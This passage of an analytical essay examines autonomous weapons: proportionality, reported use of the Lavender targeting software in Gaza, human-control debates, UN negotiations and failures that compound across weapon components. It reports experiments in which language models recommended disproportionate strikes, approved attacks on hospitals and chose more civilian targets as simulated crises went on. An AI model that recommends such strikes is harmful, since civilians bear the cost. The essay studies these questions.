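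Officers who are given the decision may still make it carelessly. In Gaza, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), Israeli officers reportedly set the score above which the Lavender software could mark a person as a target. One intelligence officer told reporters that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision, and said that nobody at a high level made such decisions.

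### Why "excessive" has no scale

Planners can use collateral damage estimation methods to roughly estimate expected civilian harm. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a family of four is at home and would die, the expected number of deaths is two. The estimate may be wrong, but investigators can sometimes count the dead and use the count to improve the method.

The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, but the two have no common unit and the treaty gives no way to convert one into the other, so nobody can check a judgement of excessiveness against a fixed scale. Armies have set very different limits on expected civilian deaths. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. +972 Magazine's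 *'Lavender'* (2024), which quotes him, reports that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Two Israeli officers told the magazine that in late 2023 their army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior Hamas member. These limits do not define what is lawful, but armies that shared a scale would be unlikely to set limits of zero and 20 for similar targets.

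Military advantage is also hard to judge from the scene of an attack, because it can vary while the picture from the munition's camera stays the same. Suppose the patrol system finds a launcher beside a house with two people inside. If this is the enemy's last launcher and its crew is preparing to fire at a city, destroying it may save hundreds of lives. If a ceasefire starts in an hour, the advantage may be small. If intelligence officers are following the launcher to find the depot that supplies it, destroying it may be a mistake.

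A commander could send the munition a value for each target and update it as the campaign changes. Software could then do the arithmetic, probably faster and more consistently than a tired staff officer. But the commander would still have made the judgement, and the munition would use an old value if the radio link failed.

Without a common scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, courts have asked how a reasonable person would have judged the attack. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable-commander test. It judges a strike by what the commander knew or could have found out beforehand,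 even if the actual harm was greater or less than expected. It also allows two reasonable commanders to reach different decisions.

This makes the test difficult to program. Courts have decided few cases from which a machine could learn, and a system trained on commanders' past decisions would learn what they did, including whatever they did wrong. The test also covers the effort made to get information. A munition might calculate correctly from an old map, but the strike could still fail the test if someone could easily have sent a drone to look.

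Li and colleagues tried to avoid the difficulty by having three experts in military law turn proportionality into a checklist, based on earlier cases, that compares expected advantage with expected harm. The checklist makes scores repeatable, but its standard is what these three experts agreed on rather than what a reasonable commander could have thought. Three other experts might have written a different list.

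Mistaking civilians for fighters also makes any limit based on a ratio allow more civilian deaths per fighter than it appears to. Suppose an army applied a limit of five bystanders per strike in the invented town, attacked all 68 flagged people, and killed five bystanders each time. It would kill 19 fighters, 49 wrongly flagged civilians and 340 bystanders. That is more than 20 civilians for each fighter, although no strike exceeded the limit. A proportionality calculation therefore needs to include the chance that the target is not a fighter.

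### Lavender

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described the Lavender software to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. In their account, distinction and proportionality were both reduced to adjustable numbers. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army responded in a statement, which The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024).

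| Matter | The officers' account | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that scored people and marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence, "not a list of confirmed military operatives" |
| Error rate | About 10 per cent, from a check of several hundred marked people | No figure |
| Human review | About 20 seconds per junior target, to confirm that he was male | Analysts must examine each target independently |
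| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and on several occasions over 100 for a senior commander | Commanders assess each strike individually and do not attack if the harm would be excessive |

The 10 per cent measures something different from the 5 per cent in the invented town. Officers reportedly checked people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 10 per cent estimates the share of *marked* people who did not belong to the armed groups, and does not have to be corrected for the number of civilians in Gaza. If that rate held for all 37,000 marked people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. In a population of 2.3 million, software could correctly classify about 99.8 per cent of the people outside the armed groups and still make that many mistakes.

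A sample of several hundred is large enough to be informative, but the figure may not have held. One officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. People added in these ways would have been more likely to be civilians than those in the sample.

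The definition of a correct answer may have been loose as well. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If the officers who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted it as correct when Lavender marked a rescue worker. Other mistakes happened after a correct identification, for instance when a militant gave his phone to his son. Checking that the target was male would not have caught any of these errors when the victim was a man.

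Human Rights Watch describes one way such software can learn, called positive-unlabelled learning. Programmers supply examples of known militants along with data on many people whose status is unknown, and the software searches the second group for people who resemble the first. A 2021 book by the head of the Israeli signals-intelligence unit suggests clues such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or repeatedly changing phones or addresses, which many civilians also do in wartime. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a population this way creates a presumption that some people are targets, when the law presumes that they are civilians. The objection is strongest if a high score was enough for an attack. If a score only prompted an analyst to look further, as the army maintains, the presumption could still have influenced the analyst's review.

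The army also denies using an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the unit's head of data science described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but could not document when and where the army used it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the reported claims cannot be fully verified without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

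The two accounts may be compatible. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the army describes what it designed the tools to do, and the officers describe what happened under pressure. He notes that the air force announced 3,600 targets struck in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time. If they had reviewed every target, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. Elliott finds careful review at that pace implausible.

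Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, that commanders can learn to spot legal problems themselves, and that scholars should treat unnamed sources with extreme caution. These are fair points about the number of lawyers, but they do not rebut the officers' account of 20-second checks, which concerns analysts. Six officers with first-hand experience are also better evidence than one. Elliott's reading seems the most plausible, though records of individual strikes could overturn it.

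If the officers are right, people under pressure repeatedly changed the numbers. One said the permitted civilian deaths per junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week, which "made it really difficult for us to attack", and then rose again. A number is quicker to apply than a standard, but it is also easy to relax quickly, and relaxing it affects every strike at once.

### Whether people must make these judgements

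In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini point out that machines fail differently from people. Researchers have induced image classifiers to label school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes that hardly any person would make. So even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, a person watching it could still prevent some of its mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the duty to take precautions probably requires a person to act as a fail-safe. The Red Cross warns that people under time pressure may rely too much on a machine's output, which would defeat the purpose of having them there.

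The argument from dignity would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Taddeo and Blanchard cite Asaro and Sharkey among those who hold that a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity, however sophisticated the machine is. Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that when a machine kills, nobody has decided whether the victim should be killed or spared. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, comparing the weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that verifying that a target is legitimate is not the same as weighing whether to take a life. A soldier who may lawfully shoot an enemy can still decide to let him go.

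One can accept this objection and still doubt how widely it applies. A commander who sends a munition after a particular launcher has decided that its crew may die, just as an artillery officer has when firing at a position. The objection is much stronger against software that selects individual people from a population, because it may select someone whom no human ever considered.

Defenders of autonomous weapons point to the conduct of human soldiers. Ronald Arkin, who led work on the ethical governor, argued that people have a poor record of obeying the law of war, and that machines could be more cautious and free of fear and anger. One of the Israeli officers made a similar case for Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He added, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." His remark supports both sides, because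 a method that removes anger may also remove the reluctance that makes people stop.

Arkin did not claim that machines had already reached this standard. How hard it is to reach depends on which people a machine has to outperform. Amoroso and Tamburrini compare the machine with a well-trained and conscientious soldier, who is much harder to beat than an exhausted one. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that armies have to fight with the soldiers they have. If a machine killed fewer civilians than those soldiers, insisting on human judgement would lead to more civilian deaths, and the argument from dignity would be the only clear remaining reason to insist on it.

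### What recent experiments measured

Researchers would have to give officers and machines the same cases under the same pressure to settle how their performance compares, but recent experiments have studied models and people separately.

In January and February 2026, Li and colleagues tested nine language models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and measured how often the models' recommendations respected the applicable legal limits.

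| Type of model | Recommendations within the law |
|---|---|
| Three leading commercial models | 85 to 92 per cent |
| Three large open models | 76 to 82 per cent |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31 to 39 per cent |

Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27 per cent. The leading models mostly erred in close cases, sometimes by misjudging proportionality when several military aims competed. Small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are legally protected. Models that identified more of the legal limits in a scenario also broke fewer of them, which suggests that the main problem was failing to identify the limits.

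The patrol system's munition could carry only a small model. Small models took about 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision, during which a launcher moving at 40 km/h would travel at least 300 m. Compressing one of them to a quarter of its size cut its decision time to 17 seconds but reduced its compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent. Newer small models may do much better.

Li and colleagues used three language models to score the answers against the experts' checklists, and all three were also among the models tested. More important for the defenders' argument, the published scores include no results from human officers. A machine's 92 per cent would be a strong result if a human staff complied in 80 per cent of the same cases, but a poor one if the staff complied in 99 per cent.

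Models may also behave differently as a crisis continues. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old. All three chose some civilian targets, with averages ranging from 0.9 civilian strikes per simulation (Gemini 2.5) to 3.5 (Llama 3.1). The average simulated civilian toll of the actions they chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Models can evidently choose actions that kill more civilians as a conflict goes on, even though they feel no anger. Testing them on one strike at a time would not detect this change.

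*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants in a hypothetical exercise had to identify a military target with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The study found some evidence that the cadets judged the benefits and risks of AI better than similar members of the public. This is mildly encouraging for using humans as a fail-safe, but the cadets were answering a survey, under none of the pressure that the Israeli officers described.

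### Attacking only objects in empty places

Defenders of autonomous weapons can avoid much of the dispute by limiting the weapons to military targets that are objects, in places without civilians. A military radar is not presumed to be civilian and cannot surrender. If nobody is nearby, the expected civilian harm is close to zero, and no reasonable commander would call it excessive. Burri similarly argues that a conscientious commander would use an autonomous weapon only where she can establish in advance that its attacks will be permissible.

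Many critics accept a version of this, including the Red Cross, which proposes limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, if a person supervises it and can stop it. For other weapons, they propose in *Filling the Empty Box* that, by default, a person choose the target, either unaided or from several that the software suggests. States could agree on exceptions. If planners have already chosen the target, a person would only need to confirm a single proposal. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require at least that confirmation even for a robot sentry on the empty border between the Koreas, because an approaching soldier may be wounded or surrendering.

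The patrol system would not meet their default if its operator merely approved the one launcher that the software proposed. They also call for stricter control of weapons that loiter, because circumstances change while the weapon is in the air. Their example is the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which the enemy may move a radar next to a school.

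Limiting weapons to empty places would also rule out their use in much of modern war. Only 18 of the 136 scenarios that Li and colleagues drew from real conflicts took place in open country or desert. Somebody also has to know that the place is still empty when the weapon strikes. If the nearest village is 3 km from the launcher by road, a car travelling at 60 km/h can arrive three minutes after a drone confirms that nobody is there.

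## Unwritten norms, and rules that differ or change

Many people object to letting a machine decide to kill a person. Unlike a commander's 500 m rule, this objection has not been written down in a form that engineers can agree to build. Written rules also cause problems, because states interpret them differently and sometimes change them while a weapon is in service.

### The Martens clause

In 1899 delegates to the first Hague peace conference could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a compromise clause under which people in cases the treaty did not cover would remain protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and the public conscience. States have repeated the clause in later treaties, including Additional Protocol I. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft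 from the expert group on autonomous weapons, also includes a version of it.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only restates that custom still binds states where no treaty applies. Others use it to interpret unclear rules, choosing the more humane of two possible meanings. On the widest reading, public conscience can make a weapon unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause redundant, and Britain argued that one still had to point to a specific rule of custom. The court praised the clause as a way of dealing with fast-changing military technology but did not choose between the readings.

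*Heed the Call* (Human Rights Watch, 2018) relies on a wide reading to argue that fully autonomous weapons would violate both humanity and the public conscience. A designer who accepts this argument should not build one. The middle reading is more useful to a designer because it favours the cautious option wherever a rule leaves a number unspecified, such as how much doubt makes a person a presumed civilian, though it does not supply the number.

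### What surveys measure

In a December 2018 poll commissioned by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Ipsos asked adults in 26 countries about the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed and 22 per cent were in favour. A repeat poll in 28 countries two years later gave almost the same result.

The latest figures come from an October 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on AI. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 94 per cent of the Britons surveyed wanted states to agree on a treaty controlling AI weapons, and support was similarly strong in France and Germany. This does not show that opposition has grown from 61 to 94 per cent, because someone who wants autonomous weapons to defend ships against missiles can still want a treaty to control them.

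Answers also depend on what people hear first. In two experiments with Americans, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz found that respondents were more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. In a later American experiment, *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought the machines made more mistakes than human-operated weapons. They found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

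These results weaken the claim that the public rejects such weapons regardless of what they do, but they do not make the polls worthless. A large, stable majority in many countries is a good reason for a government to hesitate. An engineer, however, needs to know what "no autonomous weapons" prohibits. Under the standard definition, it would rule out the guns that ships have used against missiles for decades, which most respondents probably did not have in mind. If it means "no machine may pick out a person to kill", the engineer can begin to build something. Somebody with authority has to choose between these meanings, because the poll results do not settle the choice.

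### Turning values into a design

Value-sensitive design is a method for finding out what people care about before engineers fix a product's features. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it in the 1990s. It has three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as the work proceeds:

1. Conceptual. Who will the product affect, and which of their values does it involve?
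2. Empirical. What do these people say and do when designers interview, survey or observe them?
3. Technical. Which features support or obstruct those values?

Friedman's method covers indirect stakeholders, people who never use the product but are affected by it. For the patrol system, the operator and the commander are direct stakeholders. The indirect stakeholders include the villagers in the search area, the launcher's crew, and the people living in the city the launcher can hit.

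The philosopher Ibo van de Poel added a way to connect a value to a specification through a norm. Here the value might be human dignity, and the norm might be that no machine selects a person as a target. The specification would then be that the munition's target profile, the pattern its seeker looks for, contains nothing that represents a person. The ICRC proposed nearly the same rule to the expert group in August 2026. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that the presence, proximity or contact of a person can trigger, or whose target profile otherwise represents people.

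The patrol system appears to comply because it looks for vehicles. But suppose the classifier firm finds that its product recognises launchers more reliably when it also looks for figures climbing into the cab. The profile would then partly represent people, although the munition would still aim at the vehicle. An engineer working from the value would ask whether this makes the crew the target, but one told only to "find launchers" would probably accept the improvement.

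The people under attack are the hardest to consult. An army cannot interview villagers in enemy territory about a secret weapon, and before a war it may not know which villages will be affected. Designers could ask survivors of earlier strikes, aid workers or refugees from the region, and would learn things that officers might miss, such as how farmers cover their lorries or where families go when they hear a drone. Still, a refugee who has lived abroad for ten years may not want what the villagers want, and nobody is likely to speak for the launcher's crew, who have an interest in being able to surrender.

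Consulting everyone would not resolve their conflicts. The villagers may want the munition to abort its attack whenever a house is near, while the people in the threatened city may want it to strike. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits criticised value-sensitive design in 2011 for lacking an ethical theory that could decide such cases. The method does at least make the choice visible, which helps a legislature or ministry take responsibility for it.

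Military trials have been modest. Ilse Verdiesen used the approach in a 2017 study at Delft University of Technology, surveying military and civilian staff at the Dutch defence ministry. They were more anxious about autonomous weapons than about human-operated drones, and thought that using autonomous weapons showed less respect for human life. This suggests that people familiar with the armed forces are uneasy too. In Australia, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt and colleagues, 2021) presented a checklist, a risk matrix and a plan for larger projects, based on a workshop with about a hundred people from the armed forces, industry, universities and elsewhere. Researchers then applied these tools to an imagined command system. Neither exercise tested whether consultation changes how a weapon behaves in combat, and neither included people who might come under attack.

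### One product, several readings of the law

Suppose the patrol system's manufacturer sells it to two states. Both accept distinction and proportionality, but their lawyers may disagree on questions that the software has to settle.

| Question | One reading | Another reading | What it changes in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| When must an attacker presume that a person is a civilian? | In case of doubt (Additional Protocol I) | Only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment (Britain's statement on joining the protocol) | The classifier's cutoff |
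| Are oil facilities that finance the enemy's war military objectives? | Yes, if they effectively sustain the war effort (United States) | No, the link with the fighting is too remote (many other states) | The list of permitted targets |
| May forces use cluster munitions? | No (parties to the 2008 convention) | Yes, within the general law (states outside it) | Which weapons the software may recommend |

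A state's reading of the law can also change. In its law-of-war manual, the Pentagon used to deny that any legal presumption of civilian status existed. Since July 2023 it has instructed commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. No treaty changed, but a program written for the US military from the old manual would now apply the wrong rule.

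The manufacturer can put each state's rules into a separate file, but the classifier may already contain one state's reading of the law. If the people who labelled its training pictures marked oil lorries as "targets", a customer who rejects that reading cannot easily remove it by changing the file. The manufacturer could avoid this by asking labellers for descriptions such as "oil lorry" or "missile launcher" and leaving legal conclusions to the customer's rules, which the customer's lawyers could inspect.

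In a coalition, several sets of rules can apply to the same strike. One state may own the munition, another may supply the operator, and the commander may come from a third. Allowing only the strikes that all of them permit could rule out many. If three states would each allow 80 per cent of proposed strikes, and their objections were unrelated, only about 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would pass. Commanders may then be tempted to assign each strike to whichever ally has the loosest rules. Armies already divide work in this way, and it can be lawful, but it defeats a stricter state's restriction if that state's sensors and staff do everything except launch the weapon.

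When allies' rules differ, there may be no single strictest rule to follow. One state might require a munition that loses its communications link to destroy itself at once, while another forbids it to do so over inhabited land. A munition that loses its link over a village can't obey both rules, so the allies have to agree before the mission which one takes priority.

The cluster munitions treaty shows that such rules can depend on the details of a person's role. Its parties may fight alongside states that use these weapons, but a party may not expressly request their use where it alone controls the choice of munition. A language model that drafts strike requests in a joint headquarters would therefore have to account for which country's officer it is drafting for, since the same request could be lawful for an American and forbidden to a Canadian.

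### When a state leaves a treaty

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, on 27 December 2025. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five governments pointed to the threat from Russia. Ukraine could not complete a withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, because a state at war stays bound by it until the war ends. In 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension.

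If Finland had bought a planning program in 2024, it might have come with a permanent ban on anti-personnel mines. By February 2026, the treaty banning these mines no longer bound Finland, but an older mine protocol still did, and it limits how long scattered mines may last. Engineers who simply deleted the ban would have left out the rules that still applied.

Most of Finland's NATO allies remain in the Ottawa Convention, which also forbids them to help anyone do what it bans. No single restriction on anti-personnel mines is therefore correct for the whole alliance any longer, and German transport software may have to reject a shipment that Finnish software accepts.

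National policy can change faster than treaties. President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June 2026, and the new version had not appeared by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). If the new directive weakens the requirement for human judgement, it could test OpenAI's claim that its contract preserves the old requirement.

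A designer can prepare for such changes by recording each rule's source in the software, as in the patrol system's table of requirements, along with the date the rule took effect. When a state leaves a treaty, lawyers can then search for every rule based on it and decide which to keep. A government may want to keep a limit it adopted because of a treaty if it later found that the limit also protected its own troops. The software should therefore never loosen a rule automatically when its source lapses.

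Hardware is harder to change than software. A munition built without a camera that can recognise people will still lack one when the law becomes stricter. So it makes sense to include sensors, storage for records, a second clock and anything else that would be expensive to add later from the start, and to set distances and time limits in software.

### What the UN text would ask of designers

The expert group's December 2025 draft was written for states, but much of it could be used directly in a specification. It calls for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Weapons should not be able to change their mission parameters significantly without human involvement. People should be able to deactivate them in time, or the weapons should carry a mechanism that destroys or disables them. The draft also calls for realistic testing, understandable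 interfaces, and measures against bias in data and operators' tendency to trust machines too readily. The prohibitions and measures would apply to design and development as well as use. Most of the practical measures are worded as things that states "should" do.

The patrol system's two-hour limit, fixed area and single warhead would already meet several of these provisions. A clock that disarms the munition could satisfy the provision on deactivation even with the radio jammed, because the draft offers self-deactivation as an alternative. If the language model reads a report of a clinic and adds a no-strike circle to the map, that may be a significant change to the mission parameters without human involvement, even though it further restricts where the weapon can strike. States could avoid this problem by forbidding only changes that permit more force.

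The draft also says that humanitarian law binds states and individuals, not machines. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal to place legal duties directly on AI agents, though it still allows states to build machines that follow the law.

By July 2026, requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability had been added to the draft, and the restriction to military objects, which the ICRC wanted back, had been removed. On the last day of the September session, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the draft behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The American, Russian and UN offices did not respond to the newspaper. IANS also relays Human Rights Watch's account of the result.

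| Subject | In the drafts | In the text adopted on 4 September 2026, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | The rules apply to both | No reference to either |
| Behaviour | Predictable and reliable | Removed |
| Reconstructing a decision | Explainable and traceable | Removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
| Targets that AI identifies | A person reviews them before an attack | Removed |
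| Applicable law | International law in general | Humanitarian law only |
| Human judgement and control | Required | Still required |

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) adds that the two delegations each had about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to follow the changes.

The deletions matter a good deal to designers. An engineer who wants money for testing at dusk could have cited the word "predictable", but must now first argue that the surviving requirement for judgement implies the deleted ones. One can argue this because a state can hardly exercise judgement over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Despite the deletions, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judges the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

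The agreed description now depends on what a combination of components is *capable* of, and this change may extend the text's reach. As a result, Sari suggests in EJIL: Talk!, a sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply data to one. The firm that makes the patrol system's fusion software might then be selling part of a weapon, even if it thought its product was only mapping software.

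### The talks after November 2026

The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November. Its 128 member states gave the expert group two more years of work, 2027 and 2028, instead of a mandate for a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the group will also recommend whether its text should be binding.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. It proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). In earlier talks it had stressed that more autonomy might reduce harm to civilians. Russia considers existing law sufficient. On the first day it objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the others continued informally. Two EU diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

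Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a treaty. They had asked for 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Several of these states gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The pro-treaty states argue that lawmakers did not have machines that select targets in mind when they wrote the existing rules. Russia's reply has some force, since the rule of distinction applies to any weapon, but that rule can still leave a designer without a numerical threshold to work to.

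Counts of support for a treaty range widely because they measure different things:

- 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.
- 130 have at some time expressed support for a binding instrument, by the count of Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).
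- 76 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, before the September deletions.

The vote of 163 to 5 is arguably better evidence of a public conscience than any poll, because governments are accountable for their votes. But the five include a disproportionate share of the states most likely to build these weapons, and any one of them can block a treaty under the convention's consensus rule.

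### Norms made by use

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, political scientists at the University of Southern Denmark, think the focus on treaties overlooks where many norms come from. They define norms as standards of what is appropriate, and armed forces can create them by repeatedly doing something, even if nobody debates the practice and it never becomes law. They point to armed drones, which made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states and left governments agreeing less than before about when force is lawful.

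Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, apply this to design. An engineer who chooses a broad target profile so that the weapon misses fewer real targets also includes more objects that nobody meant to attack. This choice decides who bears the risk, though it may look like a technical setting. Their main evidence comes from air defence. As these systems became more automated, operators had less to do, but what remained became harder. Often they could only veto an attack within a short time, without understanding how the system reached its result or being able to check it. Armies kept using the systems, and Bode and colleagues think this weak control came to count as normal.

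There is good evidence of what happened to operators, but the evidence on norms is less conclusive. A practice can persist because it is cheap or because nobody has noticed it, even if nobody thinks it is right. It can also provoke the opposite norm. Bode and Huelss's history includes chemical weapons, which states stigmatised after armies had used them in the First World War, and blinding lasers, which states banned before they were fully operational. Use therefore influences norms but does not determine them. It probably has most influence when outsiders cannot see what is happening. After a UN panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, the manufacturer insisted that an operator must press a button before the drone can attack. Outsiders could not establish which mode the users had chosen, so they could not easily object to it.

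Tuning a weapon to prevailing norms can gradually lower the standard those norms set. Suppose an army's software gives operators as long to review a target as they took on average in the last campaign. The limit starts at 60 seconds, but under pressure operators finish 20 per cent sooner. The next version allots 48 seconds, and if the pattern continues, the fifth revision allots about 20. Each version matches accepted practice, but nobody has decided that 20 seconds is enough.

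Training data can drift in the same way. If the patrol system's munition destroys a crane but the strike is recorded as hitting a launcher, the next classifier may learn to classify similar cranes as launchers. Retraining on the army's own strike records would make the mistake more likely, and later records would seem to confirm it.

Keeping every norm as it was when the weapon entered service would avoid the drift, but it would also block justified changes. If autonomous weapons turned out to spare civilians better than soldiers do, people would have good reason to accept them more readily. The army should therefore ask what evidence justifies a change. Operators now approve targets in 20 seconds, but that is only evidence of habit. Comparing wrongful approvals at 20 and 60 seconds would show whether the extra time protects anyone. Investigators would have to make that comparison without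 relying on the weapon's own records, and the commander or ministry that set the original 60 seconds would have to approve any new figure.

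## Keeping limits in force when components are combined

Every firm that supplies the patrol system can show that its own part complies with the army's limits, but the system may still attack a launcher beside a hospital. The 500 m rule depends on one part to recognise the vehicle, another to locate it, and another to supply the locations of hospitals. Each part relies on what the previous one passes on, and information needed to apply a limit can be lost between them.

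### How a limit disappears between two parts

Suppose the classifier examines a picture taken at dusk and returns "missile launcher, 0.62". The second firm designed its fusion software for mapping, so its message format has a field for vehicle type but none for the score. The software passes on only "missile launcher" and a position. The language model then reports to the operator, as fact, that a missile launcher is parked 2 km north of the village. The operator sees no sign that the classifier was uncertain, even though every program worked as its makers intended.

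Discarding low scores does not solve this. If the fusion software drops every sighting below 0.6, sightings that scored 0.61 and 0.99 still look equally certain to the operator.

Old information can similarly come to look new. A record's date may show when an analyst last looked at a place or when a computer last copied the file. If the planning software copies the hospital list every morning and stamps it with that day's date, the list will satisfy the munition's requirement for a current map, even if the satellite picture it is based on is two years old. Short delays also matter, because the launcher can move 330 m in the 30 seconds its position takes to reach the munition.

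A supplier's terms may not bind later buyers. Suppose the classifier firm forbids strikes without human approval, but sells its product to the fusion firm, which sells a combined package to the arms manufacturer, which supplies the army. The army has no contract with the classifier firm, so the term binds the army only if both later contracts repeat it. Such long chains are normal. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that autonomous weapons usually need data and communications from companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and SpaceX, which also serve civilian customers. She adds that the European Union's AI Act, which regulates many of these companies' products, does not apply to military use.

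Rules for weapons may also fail to cover the software that proposes targets. If a person formally makes the decision, a ministry can classify the software as decision support and exempt it from the policy on autonomous weapons. But van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) observe in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that a program that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile can lead someone further down the chain to use force. The exemption makes sense only if the person can tell when the software is wrong.

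People often can't check an automated system's proposals, or don't try. Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on such a system, which leads people to stop monitoring it and accept its recommendations. Experience can encourage this bias. If 95 of the last 100 proposals were sound, an operator who approved them all without looking was right 95 times and saved a lot of time.

### Five stages at 99 per cent

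In the patrol system, five stages have to respect the 500 m rule: the classifier, the fusion software, the language model, the operator and the munition. Suppose each does so in 99 per cent of the cases where the rule matters, and none can correct another's mistake. If their failures are independent, the share of cases in which the rule holds is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951

or 95.1 per cent. Each supplier can truthfully report one failure in 100, but the army gets about one in 20. To reach 99 per cent overall, each stage would have to respect the rule about 99.8 per cent of the time.

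Failures are often not independent, because several stages use the same data. If a clinic is missing from the map, the language model does not mention it, the operator does not see it and the munition does not avoid it. This overlap means the rule holds in more cases than it would if the failures were independent. If every failure came from the map, all five stages would fail together in 1 per cent of cases, and the rule would hold in the other 99 per cent. But adding more checks that rely on the same map would not catch any of those failures.

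The table gives the number of violations in 1,000 cases, assuming that a final check catches 90 per cent of violations, except those caused by a map it shares with the other stages.

| Source of each stage's failures | No final check | Final check with the same map | Final check with its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own mistakes | 49 | 5 | 5 |
| Half its own mistakes, half the map | 30 | 7 | 3 |
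| The map | 10 | 10 | 1 |

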